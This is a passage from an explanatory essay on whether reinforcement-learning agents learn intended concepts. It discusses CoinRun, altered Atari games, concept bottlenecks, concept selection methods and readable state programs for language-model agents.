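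They also tested whether the agent used some of these features, by editing the network's weights to make it blind to them. The original agent failed 0.37% of levels by hitting a buzzsaw. Removing the buzzsaw feature raised this to 12.76%, while other kinds of failure hardly changed. But when they made the buzzsaws themselves invisible, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels that way. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which a researcher looking only at the labelled feature would have missed.

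Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features only in agents trained on many different levels. A network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level took and to rely on irrelevant background objects. Their "diversity hypothesis" is that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if training is varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction. In CoinRun, where the layout of objects varies, they found features for objects.

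They tested the hypothesis by training two networks on each of seven different numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's features were interpretable. The table shows averages over both networks, and the last column also averages over both researchers.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
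| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

The trend is clear, but the ratings are rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable, while the other judged 8.75% interpretable. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had been trained on, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven", and their results support it for one layer of one kind of network in one game.

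They also don't expect variety alone to produce a feature, because the feature has to be relevant to the task. On their account, seeing more kitchens would not lead the dishwashing robot to develop a feature for blue rims.

The variety in training levels that makes features interpretable also does not ensure that the agent uses the right ones. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, as many as in the last row of the table, and the agents still ignored the coin. Although the layouts varied, the coin was always in the same position relative to the end of the level.

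### Pong and the opponent's paddle

In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that agents can rely on the opponent's paddle in this way. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's decision, showed the ball and both paddles, as expected for a sensible player. But when the researchers hid the opponent, the agent could no longer catch the ball. They traced and repaired the problem using an agent built from human-named concepts.

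Hiding the opponent gives the agent a kind of screen it has never seen, which might confuse it for other reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports a better test, in which the opponent stays visible but stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. This should make the game no harder for someone watching the ball. The table shows the agent's points minus the opponent's, where 21 is a perfect win.

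| Player | Normal opponent | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| Human participants | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

DQN went from winning by about 21–2 to losing by about 21–6. The performance of IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of the game at once and uses a more complex network, fell very little. All three agents had the same objective, so the reward did not determine whether they would depend on the opponent.

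The result also weakens the inference that an agent that wins at Pong must be tracking the ball. The PPO agent in Anand and colleagues' study won every point, but it may have got some of its information from the opponent's paddle. That could be another reason why probes predicted the game's variables so poorly. The later layers of Cross and colleagues' network matched labels for the ball and both paddles taken together, but this doesn't show which of them the network relied on, because the opponent's paddle follows the ball.

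### Simplified Atari games

The Pong test comes from a collection of altered Atari games. *HackAtari* (2024) presented 50 variations on 16 games, and by 2025 the collection had more than 224 variations on over 33 games. Blüml and colleagues alter a game by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs. They focused on changes that should not make a game harder for a person, because a drop in score on a harder game would be weak evidence of what the agent had learned.

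The agents trained on the original games for 200 million frames, more than 900 hours of play at normal speed. For comparison, each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played the altered version for 15. The analysis includes 128 people and 15 games. The table gives average scores on the original and altered versions of some of these games.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
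|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all the cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

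People improved in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA coped better overall than the other standard agents, but its score fell by more than half in 10 games. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, PPO's score fell sharply even though nothing could hit the chicken any more.

The comparison with people has some weaknesses. Everyone played the altered game last, so practice probably explains part of their improvement. In a sample page of instructions, the player also learns that all the cars have stopped, which an agent has no way to learn in advance. And people often started with far lower scores than the agents. In Breakout, IMPALA's score fell by three-quarters but was still more than seven times the average person's. The tests are stronger evidence that agents depend on details of their training games than that people play these games well.

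A lower score also doesn't show which stand-in an agent was using, or whether it was using one. In Breakout, the agents may have failed to recognise a ball that looked different. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to reach her joey, but the game also gives points for punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues note that agents put killing enemies ahead of rescuing the joey. An agent that does so is following its reward, so the failure is partly due to what the game rewards. Only some of these failures closely resemble CoinRun, where the agent passes up the coin that earned it reward in training.

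Blüml and colleagues also tested PPO agents that receive information about objects instead of the raw screen. Colour changes had little effect on these agents, but most changes to gameplay still lowered their scores considerably.

### A missing concept or an unused one

When an agent runs past the coin, its network may have no usable representation of coins, or it may represent the coin without acting on it. It may also use the coin but give more weight to the right-hand end of the level. The behaviour looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Retraining the output layers could be enough if the network already represents the coin; otherwise, the earlier layers have to learn it.

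The evidence so far is mixed on whether agents that fail to pursue the coin still represent it. Hilton and colleagues found a coin feature in a network trained only on levels with the coin at the end, which suggests that the concept can be present. Langosco and colleagues found that the coin had no discernible effect on their critic's estimates. But the two studies used different networks and slightly different versions of the game, and neither finding shows what the other agent would do. The success of agents trained with the coin's position randomised in only 2% of levels suggests that coins are easy to learn about. However, those agents had the varied levels from the start, so their success doesn't show that the failed agents already represented the coin.

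Two measurements on the same failed agent would bring researchers much closer to an answer. They could first train a probe on its frozen layers to detect coins in the middle of levels, far from the end wall. They would need to compare the result with a probe of an untrained network, as in the Atari probe experiments. They could then remove or strengthen whatever the probe had found, much as Hilton and colleagues removed the buzzsaw feature, and check whether the agent's moves changed.

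| Probe detects the coin | Edit changes the agent's moves | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No, in any layer | Not applicable | The concept is missing, or in a form the probe cannot read |
| Yes | No | The concept is present but unused |
| Yes | Yes | The agent uses the concept but gives more weight to something else |

Even then, an edit that has no effect might have missed the representation that matters, since Hilton and colleagues' network had more than one representation of buzzsaws. In the Pong and Atari tests, the researchers changed only the game, so their results show what the agents depend on but not what else their networks contain.

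### Choosing between concepts that fit the same data

AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* that training data alone often cannot determine the right concept. Suppose a system earns reward for images of smiling people, which all have "happy" written on them, while images of unsmiling people have "sad" written on them. The expression and the text always match, so the system can earn reward without distinguishing them. Later it learns to change the text and produces unsmiling faces with "happy" written on them. Armstrong calls this "model splintering" because the features on which someone built a goal no longer occur together.

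If $n$ states lie outside the training set $D$, then $2^n$ different yes-or-no concepts agree with the training labels on every state in $D$. Something other than the training data must therefore determine which of these concepts the agent learns.

Armstrong also points out that the alternative concepts are harder to identify than they seem. Suppose a system is trained on images of one digit above another, where two zeros have the label "zero" and two ones have the label "one". A person sees two features that could determine the label, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of either zero would fit the labels just as well, as would hundreds of other fragments. If the system then sees unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it can work out that the top and bottom digits can differ, and propose several candidate concepts, one for each way of extending the labels. In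 CoinRun, unlabelled levels with the coin in the middle would lead the system to propose "touch the coin" and "reach the end", and a person could choose between them.

One reply is that no real learner treats all $2^n$ concepts alike. Neural networks have inductive biases, or tendencies to learn some patterns before others, and most of the alternatives are arbitrary patterns that a network would hardly ever learn. Armstrong partly agrees. If a system learns from videos of happy people, he thinks "actual people being happy" explains the labels far more simply than the movements of Jupiter's moons do, but he says "videos of happy people" fits them even better. He strongly believes, but has not proved, that a system with a good model of the world could find the intended concept among the leading candidates.

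The experiments show that inductive bias determines which concept an agent learns, but that this is often not the one the designers wanted. The maze agent consistently preferred the yellow gem, though its reward in training had not favoured colour over shape. Langosco and colleagues conclude that when the training data doesn't settle which concept to learn, failure is unavoidable unless the learner's biases happen to match the designers' intentions. The natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't help much here, since "coin" and "right-hand end" are both natural concepts. IMPALA's result in Pong suggests that designers can sometimes improve the biases by changing the network or the training method, but Blüml and colleagues offer only possible reasons why it did better.

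The other reply is to collect more varied data, and the CoinRun results are the best evidence for it. This is consistent with Armstrong's argument, which concerns a fixed set of data, because moving the coin in some training levels adds states to $D$ in which "go right" earns less than "go to the coin". Somebody has to suspect the stand-in first, though. Langosco and colleagues knew to move the coin, but agents had been winning at Pong for years before anyone noticed how much they relied on the opponent's paddle. Armstrong wants a method that works without perfect training data because, he says, nobody will ever have it.

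More varied data also helps only if the reward distinguishes the concept from its stand-in. The designers of the dishwashing robot could put the neighbour's plates on both sides of the sink. If the robot got more reward for returning them to the correct shelf, it would learn to stop sorting by side. If it got the same reward for a clean plate on any shelf, it would have no reason to attend to the rim. The robot might still learn from unlabelled images that rim colour and side are separate features, but it would have no reward information about either one to generalize from.

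## Giving the agent human concepts from the start

Designers can also list the concepts they care about and build the agent around them. For those concepts, the agent passes two of the three tests almost by construction, because its internal state can express them and anyone can read them there. It can still fail the third test by using a listed concept in a way nobody intended, or by not using it at all.

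### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck splits the agent into two parts. One part, $g$, turns the input into values for a list of human-named concepts, and the other, $f$, chooses the action from those values alone:

$$s\ \xrightarrow{\;g\;}\ (c_1,\dots,c_k)\ \xrightarrow{\;f\;}\ a.$$

The input can affect the action only through the concept values. If the agent makes a bad move, a person can look for the wrong value and correct it, or remove a concept.

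Delfosse and colleagues build two successive bottlenecks into their Atari agents. The first lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position, size and colour. The second computes relations between objects, such as distance and velocity, using formulas that a person chose. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these values, and a standard algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree. In one state of a skiing game, for instance, the tree steers right because the left-hand flag is more than 15 pixels from the skier.

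In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Saulières distinguishes policies that an agent learns in a readable form from surrogate models, which are readable copies of an opaque policy. The decision tree is a surrogate for the small network, but the tree itself plays the game, so its branches show how it chooses its moves.

In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then let a random player run for 100,000 frames and found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide. To fix the problem, they deleted the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting agent could play with the opponent visible or hidden, and it won the normal game by 17.5 points on average, compared with 17.2 for the agent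 with the full list.

The bottleneck therefore made the mistake easy to find and remove, but did not prevent it. "The opponent's paddle" is as much a human concept as "the ball", and the reward did not specify which of the two the agent should follow. Deleting a concept also rules out good uses of it. A good player might watch the opponent to decide where to aim, and the repaired agent can't. It still wins by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach.

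In Boxing, the agent scored 97.1 with the full list of concepts but only 69.0 after the researchers removed the ones they considered unimportant. The removed concepts included the fighters' previous positions and velocities, so the agent may have lost information about how the opponent was moving.

Giving an agent human concepts can't make up for a poor reward. In the skiing game, the agent has to pass between pairs of flags, but the game rewards this only at the end. Delfosse and colleagues used the agent's concepts to write an extra reward for being close to both flags of the next pair. The agent learned to stop between the flags, and began to ski properly only when they also rewarded speed.

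### Selecting concepts by their effect on value

The designers may have far more candidate concepts than they want the agent to use. Raman and colleagues propose a method, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), that picks at most $k$ yes-or-no concepts from a bank of $K$. Two states fall into the same group if every selected concept has the same value in both. The cost of merging them is the largest difference between their action values:

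$$D_{s,s'}=\max_a|Q(s,a)-Q(s',a)|.$$

Let $x_j$ be 1 if the method selects concept $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $Y_{s,s'}$ be 1 if it counts the two states as separated. The method then solves

$$\min_{x,Y}\ \sum_{s,s'}D_{s,s'}\,(1-Y_{s,s'})$$

subject to four constraints:

1. It selects at most $k$ concepts: $\sum_j x_j\le k$.
2. A pair counts as separated only if some selected concept differs between the two states: $Y_{s,s'}\le\sum_j x_j\,\mathbf 1[c_j(s)\ne c_j(s')]$.
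3. A pair counts as separated only if every pair with a larger difference does too: $Y_{s,s'}\le Y_{t,t'}$ whenever $D_{s,s'}<D_{t,t'}$.
4. Among pairs of states with different best actions, at least a share $\rho$ must be separated.

Raman and colleagues give an example with four states in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. The agent can move left, move right or stay, and it earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins in state 1 or 3. It may use only one concept, either $c_1$, "the number is even", or $c_2$, "the number is divisible by 3". They report that the agent earns 9.5 with $c_1$ and 9.1 with $c_2$.

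A discount factor of 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in each state reproduce these figures. With $c_1$, the agent stays in odd-numbered states, which are worth 10, and moves out of even-numbered ones, which are worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The average is 9.5. With $c_2$, the agent must take the same action in states 1, 2 and 4. If it moves right, states 1 to 4 are worth 9.1, 9, 10 and 8.19, and the average is about 9.1.

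The selection method, which uses the action values, gives the same result. In states 1 and 3, staying is worth 10 and moving either way is worth 9.1. In states 2 and 4, staying is worth 8.1 and moving either way is worth 9. Concept $c_1$ merges only states with identical action values, so its penalty is 0. Concept $c_2$ merges state 1 with states 2 and 4, for a penalty of 1.9 per pair, or 3.8 in total.

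But only $c_2$ can distinguish state 1 from state 3. The reward is the same in both, so the method would discard $c_2$ even if the designers cared which of the two the agent was in.

Raman and colleagues tested the method in five environments, with six runs in each, and had it select a quarter of the candidate concepts. They compared it with three simpler rules, which were picking concepts at random, picking those that are true in close to half of the states ("variance"), and picking those that leave the least variation in action values ("greedy"). The agent received exact concept values in one set of tests and values predicted from images by a neural network in another. The table compares the method's rewards with those of the best simpler rule.

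| Environment | Task | Exact concepts | Predicted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a cart | 159% better | At least 58% better |
| MiniGrid | Find a key and open a door | 28% better | Best or close to it |
| Boxing | Outbox an opponent | 5% better | Best or close to it |
| Glucose | Choose insulin doses for a simulated patient | 44% better | No separate test, as predictions were exact |
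| Pong | Return the ball | Poor | Best or close to it |

In MiniGrid, the method chose an average of three of the four concepts for the direction the agent is facing, while the variance and greedy rules chose none of them. These concepts are a sensible choice because the agent can't navigate without knowing which way it faces. But the percentages can overstate how good an agent is. An agent with only two CartPole concepts never scored above 38 on a scale from 0 to 100.

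Pong is the clear exception. The method did poorly there when it had exact values for the concepts, even though Pong's bank of 228 candidates was by far the largest for which the paper gives a total. Raman and colleagues say the selected concepts were better able to exploit uncertainty in the predictions, but they did not test this explanation.

They also tested what happens when a person corrects the agent's concept values during play. In most environments, they first weakened the agents by training them for less time. They then corrected half of the concepts, chosen at random. Agents with concepts from the new method still did best, by 87% in MiniGrid and 40% in CartPole, but by only 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing.

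### Guarantees and the birds test

Raman and colleagues prove that their method finds the selection with the smallest worst-case merging cost. They can then insert this cost into the bound on lost reward for approximate abstractions. The proof assumes that $\rho$ is 0 and that the third constraint holds, but in the experiments they set $\rho$ to 0.75, lowered it if no solution existed, and dropped the third constraint because it worsened results in CartPole.

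Without that constraint, the method can merge two very different states in order to separate many pairs that differ only slightly. Suppose the agent may use only one concept. One candidate separates a single pair of states that differ by 1, and another separates five pairs that differ by 0.3 each. The method chooses the second because it removes a total difference of 1.5, but the worst remaining merger is then between states that differ by 1 instead of 0.3. If the pair that differs by 1 is "hazard" and "no hazard", the designers might well prefer the first candidate. The method also uses estimated action values and only the states that a trained agent visits, so a rare hazard may not appear in the calculation.

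The paper's abstract claims that the method "automatically recovers manually curated concept sets". The evidence comes from labelled bird photographs, with no actions, rewards or later consequences. Each photograph has values for 312 concepts, and most researchers use a standard, manually chosen subset of 112. Raman and colleagues replaced the difference in action values with 1 for two birds of different species and 0 for two of the same species. Their method picked the same 112 concepts, and with only 80 it came within 0.6% of that subset's performance.

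However, the variance rule picked the same 112 concepts even though it ignores the species. The test therefore can't show that decision relevance explains the match with human choices. The variance rule did worse in the five control tasks, but Raman and colleagues did not compare their selections with a person's in any of them.

People had also defined every candidate concept in advance, so the study tests whether an algorithm can choose among human concepts, not whether it can discover them. The algorithm chooses concepts by their effect on reward. If the dishwashing robot's bank included "has a blue rim", adding that concept would separate only plates with equal action values, so it would not improve the objective the algorithm optimizes. The designers could force the method to include the concept by fixing its $x_j$ at 1, but the robot would still have no reason to act on it.

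### Concepts from instructions

Designers can also describe the task in words. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, trained simulated robot arms by imitation, so the agent copied demonstrations and received no reward. Their method first turns the scene into a list of named objects and colours. A language model, GPT-4, reads the user's instruction $\ell$ and says for each kind of object and each colour whether it matters. The result is a mask that marks the relevant objects with ones and everything else with zeros. If $\hat f(s,\ell)$ is this masked scene, the policy $\pi$ learns by minimising

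$$\mathbb E\,\bigl\lVert\pi(\hat f(s,\ell))-a\bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $a$ is the demonstrated action. The policy never sees the instruction itself, only the mask.

The simulator has 29 kinds of object and 81 colours or textures. Peng and colleagues used 13 tasks, such as picking up "something to drink water out of" or sweeping a block without touching a pan. They gave the agents 10 to 50 demonstrations and tested each on 20 scenes. They also asked 18 people to list the relevant features by hand and, separately, to correct GPT-4's lists.

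Agents given a list of relevant features succeeded more often than ordinary imitation learners at every number of demonstrations tested. GPT-4's lists worked about as well as those people wrote, and took significantly less human time even when a person checked them. Three of the researchers decided what counted as a correct list, so a user with unusual priorities might have agreed less with GPT-4.

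The method also worked better when conditions changed. In one test, agents trained on objects in some colours were tested with new colours or an extra, irrelevant object. In another, agents that had learned to fetch a tomato or an apple when only one was present were told "Bring me a fruit" with both on the table. The masked agents did better than an imitation learner trained with added noise. Agents given both the full image and the mask also outperformed that learner, so the benefit remained even when agents could see the detail the mask removed.

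Instructions can preserve a distinction that the reward function leaves out. If the designers tell the dishwashing robot to put the blue-rimmed plates on a separate shelf, the language model can mark those plates as relevant. An instruction to "wash the dishes" doesn't indicate whether the rim matters, and the model may well treat it as decoration. Even when the model marks every plate, a mask of ones and zeros shows where the plates are but not their colour, so a robot that has to sort two kinds of plate in one task would need two masks or the full image.

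Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant features must be visible in a single scene, easy to separate from the background and expressible in words. They note that relative position may be hard to describe. They also tried the method on Spot, a four-legged robot, with one demonstration each for fetching fruit and throwing away a drink. The robot completed both tasks consistently, and most of its failures happened when the software found an object but could not describe it properly.

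### Concepts from comparisons

In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) show people three robot movements and ask which two are most similar, because people can often see that two things differ without being able to say how. The robot learns a representation from these answers before it learns reward functions for particular people and tasks.

This order matters for distinctions that the current reward omits. Suppose a person sees the robot shelve a plain plate, shelve another plain plate more slowly, and shelve a blue-rimmed plate. If the person picks the two plain plates as the most similar pair, that is evidence that the rim matters more than speed. The representation can then keep the rim even if the first reward function ignores it, so that a later one can use it. An encoder trained only on the first reward could already have discarded the rim.

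A person who isn't thinking about ownership may instead group the plates by speed. Comparisons can reveal a distinction only if the examples vary in it. There are 161,700 ways to choose three movements from 100, so people can answer only a small fraction of the possible questions. Someone still has to choose examples that differ in the ways that matter.

### Readable memory for language-model agents

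Recent agents often have a large language model choose their actions, and they usually give it the whole history of the task at every step. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replace that history with a short state that a program updates:

$$s_t=\phi(s_{t-1},o_t,a_{t-1}).$$

Here $o_t$ is the latest observation and $a_{t-1}$ the previous action. The state is a set of named fields, such as the agent's location, the object it is holding and the places it has searched. The model that acts, GPT-5.6 Luna, stays fixed. A second copy of the same model writes and revises candidate programs. A search then selects programs that use little text and keep at least 90% of the original agent's success in the search trials.

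The researchers tested the programs on 254 new instances of ten types of text-based household and science tasks. Over three runs, agents with the short state succeeded 81.9% of the time, compared with 80.2% for agents with the full history, a difference well within the margin of error. The programs cut the average input by up to 71% in the household tasks and up to 57% in the science tasks. For two of the ten types, though, the search produced a program that has no named concepts and just keeps the last 40 steps.

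Chittepu and colleagues then tested whether the agents used the other eight programs' fields. They deleted one group of fields from the copy of the state that the model saw, while the program kept updating the full version. They also counted how often the model named each field's contents in its reasoning or actions. The table shows both sets of results, and the counts come from the household tasks.

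| Field group | Share of all mentions | Change in success when hidden (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress and control | 2.4% | −36.1 |
| Recent observations | 10.5% | −29.3 |
| Places already searched | 20.4% | −29.1 |
| Objects and containers | 21.0% | −15.5 |
| Last action and its result | 2.8% | −10.0 |
| Inventory | 3.8% | −8.5 |
| Current location | 16.3% | −5.2 |
| Target or goal | 22.8% | +0.5 |

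The agents used most of these fields, but how often they mentioned a field did not reliably show how much they needed it. In one type of task, the agent has to clean an object and put it somewhere. The agent never named the flags that record which objects are clean, but hiding them reduced success from 73% to 4%. Without the flags, the agent found the object, picked it up and kept cleaning it until it ran out of steps. This is direct evidence that the agent used the concept "clean" as intended.

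Hiding the target field had no measurable effect because the task description, which the agent always sees, already states the goal. The agent still used the concept but took it from the description, so such tests can miss a concept that is available from another source. Similarly, the CoinRun network could detect buzzsaws without the feature that researchers had removed. The sizes of the drops are also only roughly comparable, because some groups of fields appear in all eight programs and others in only four, five or seven.

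These readable fields are weak evidence that pressure to succeed produces human concepts. A language model trained on human text wrote the programs, so it had the words "clean", "inventory" and "location" before the search began. The search only determined which of them were worth keeping. The search's instructions also told the model to remove any field that was no longer useful. For instance, one program deletes its list of places left to search once the agent has found its target.

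A household agent of this kind could therefore fail to track whether a vase is intact, just as the delivery robot did. But its designers can read the program, notice that there is no field for the vase, and add one. This is easier than probing a neural network, but it still takes work, because the eight programs with named fields are 165 to 428 lines long and much of that code interprets sentences such as "you arrive at" a place.

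### Labels, mistakes and leaks

Training a concept bottleneck requires the true value of each concept in many examples. Raman and colleagues trained their image-based predictors on 50,000 steps of play, so covering all 228 candidate concepts for Pong would take 11.4 million labels. A simulator already contains these values, but images from a kitchen camera would have to be labeled separately. Selecting a quarter of the concepts would leave fewer predictors to train, but the selection method first requires data on how every candidate varies across the states it compares.

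Predicted concepts are also sometimes wrong, and the chance of at least one error grows with the number of concepts. If an agent uses 57 concepts, each correct 95% of the time with independent errors, all 57 are correct only about 5% of the time. Many of these errors may not affect the action, but some do. In CartPole, agents using three concepts scored up to 77 with 95% accuracy, but only up to 43 with 85% accuracy.

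Raman and colleagues adjusted a second version of their method, DRS-log, for such errors. Suppose a concept differs between two states and its predictor is correct with probability $\delta$. The predictions still differ if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$\delta^2+(1-\delta)^2.$$

At 85% accuracy, the chance that the concept's predictions for the two states differ is 0.745. Adding a second, equally accurate concept that separates the same states raises the chance that at least one prediction differs to 1 − 0.255² ≈ 0.935. Overlapping concepts can therefore be useful, though they take up places on the list. The calculation assumes random errors. Raman and colleagues also prove that if an adversary could choose the errors, even very accurate predictors could merge the two states whose separation matters most.

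The agent can't use a concept that is missing from the list. Delfosse and colleagues point out that their objects and relations don't describe the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, which the player has to navigate. Some earlier designs add a side channel that passes unnamed information to the part that chooses actions. This can make up for missing concepts, but the named concepts then no longer account for everything the agent does. Delfosse and colleagues left out the side channel for this reason.

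Information can also leak through the named concepts themselves. A predictor usually gives a score rather than a yes or no, and Raman and colleagues pass these scores on unrounded. Three yes-or-no values allow only eight combinations, but three scores can be slightly different in almost every state. For example, a predictor for "this is a plate" might give slightly lower scores to plates with a blue rim, and the policy could learn to respond to that difference. Leakage might also have contributed to the method's better performance in Pong with predicted concepts, because scores can carry details that exact yes-or-no values leave out.

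Raman and colleagues train the predictors before the policy, so the reward can't cause the predictors to encode extra useful information in their scores. Rounding the scores would remove more of this extra information, but it would also discard information about how certain each prediction is.

Rounding would not help if the predictor had learned the wrong concept. Delfosse and colleagues read the objects' positions from the console's memory, so the position labeled "ball" always belonged to the ball. A network trained to locate the ball from ordinary Pong images could predict nearly the right height from the opponent's paddle. Deleting the opponent from the list of concepts would then leave the agent just as dependent on it, and someone would again have to hide the paddle to discover this.
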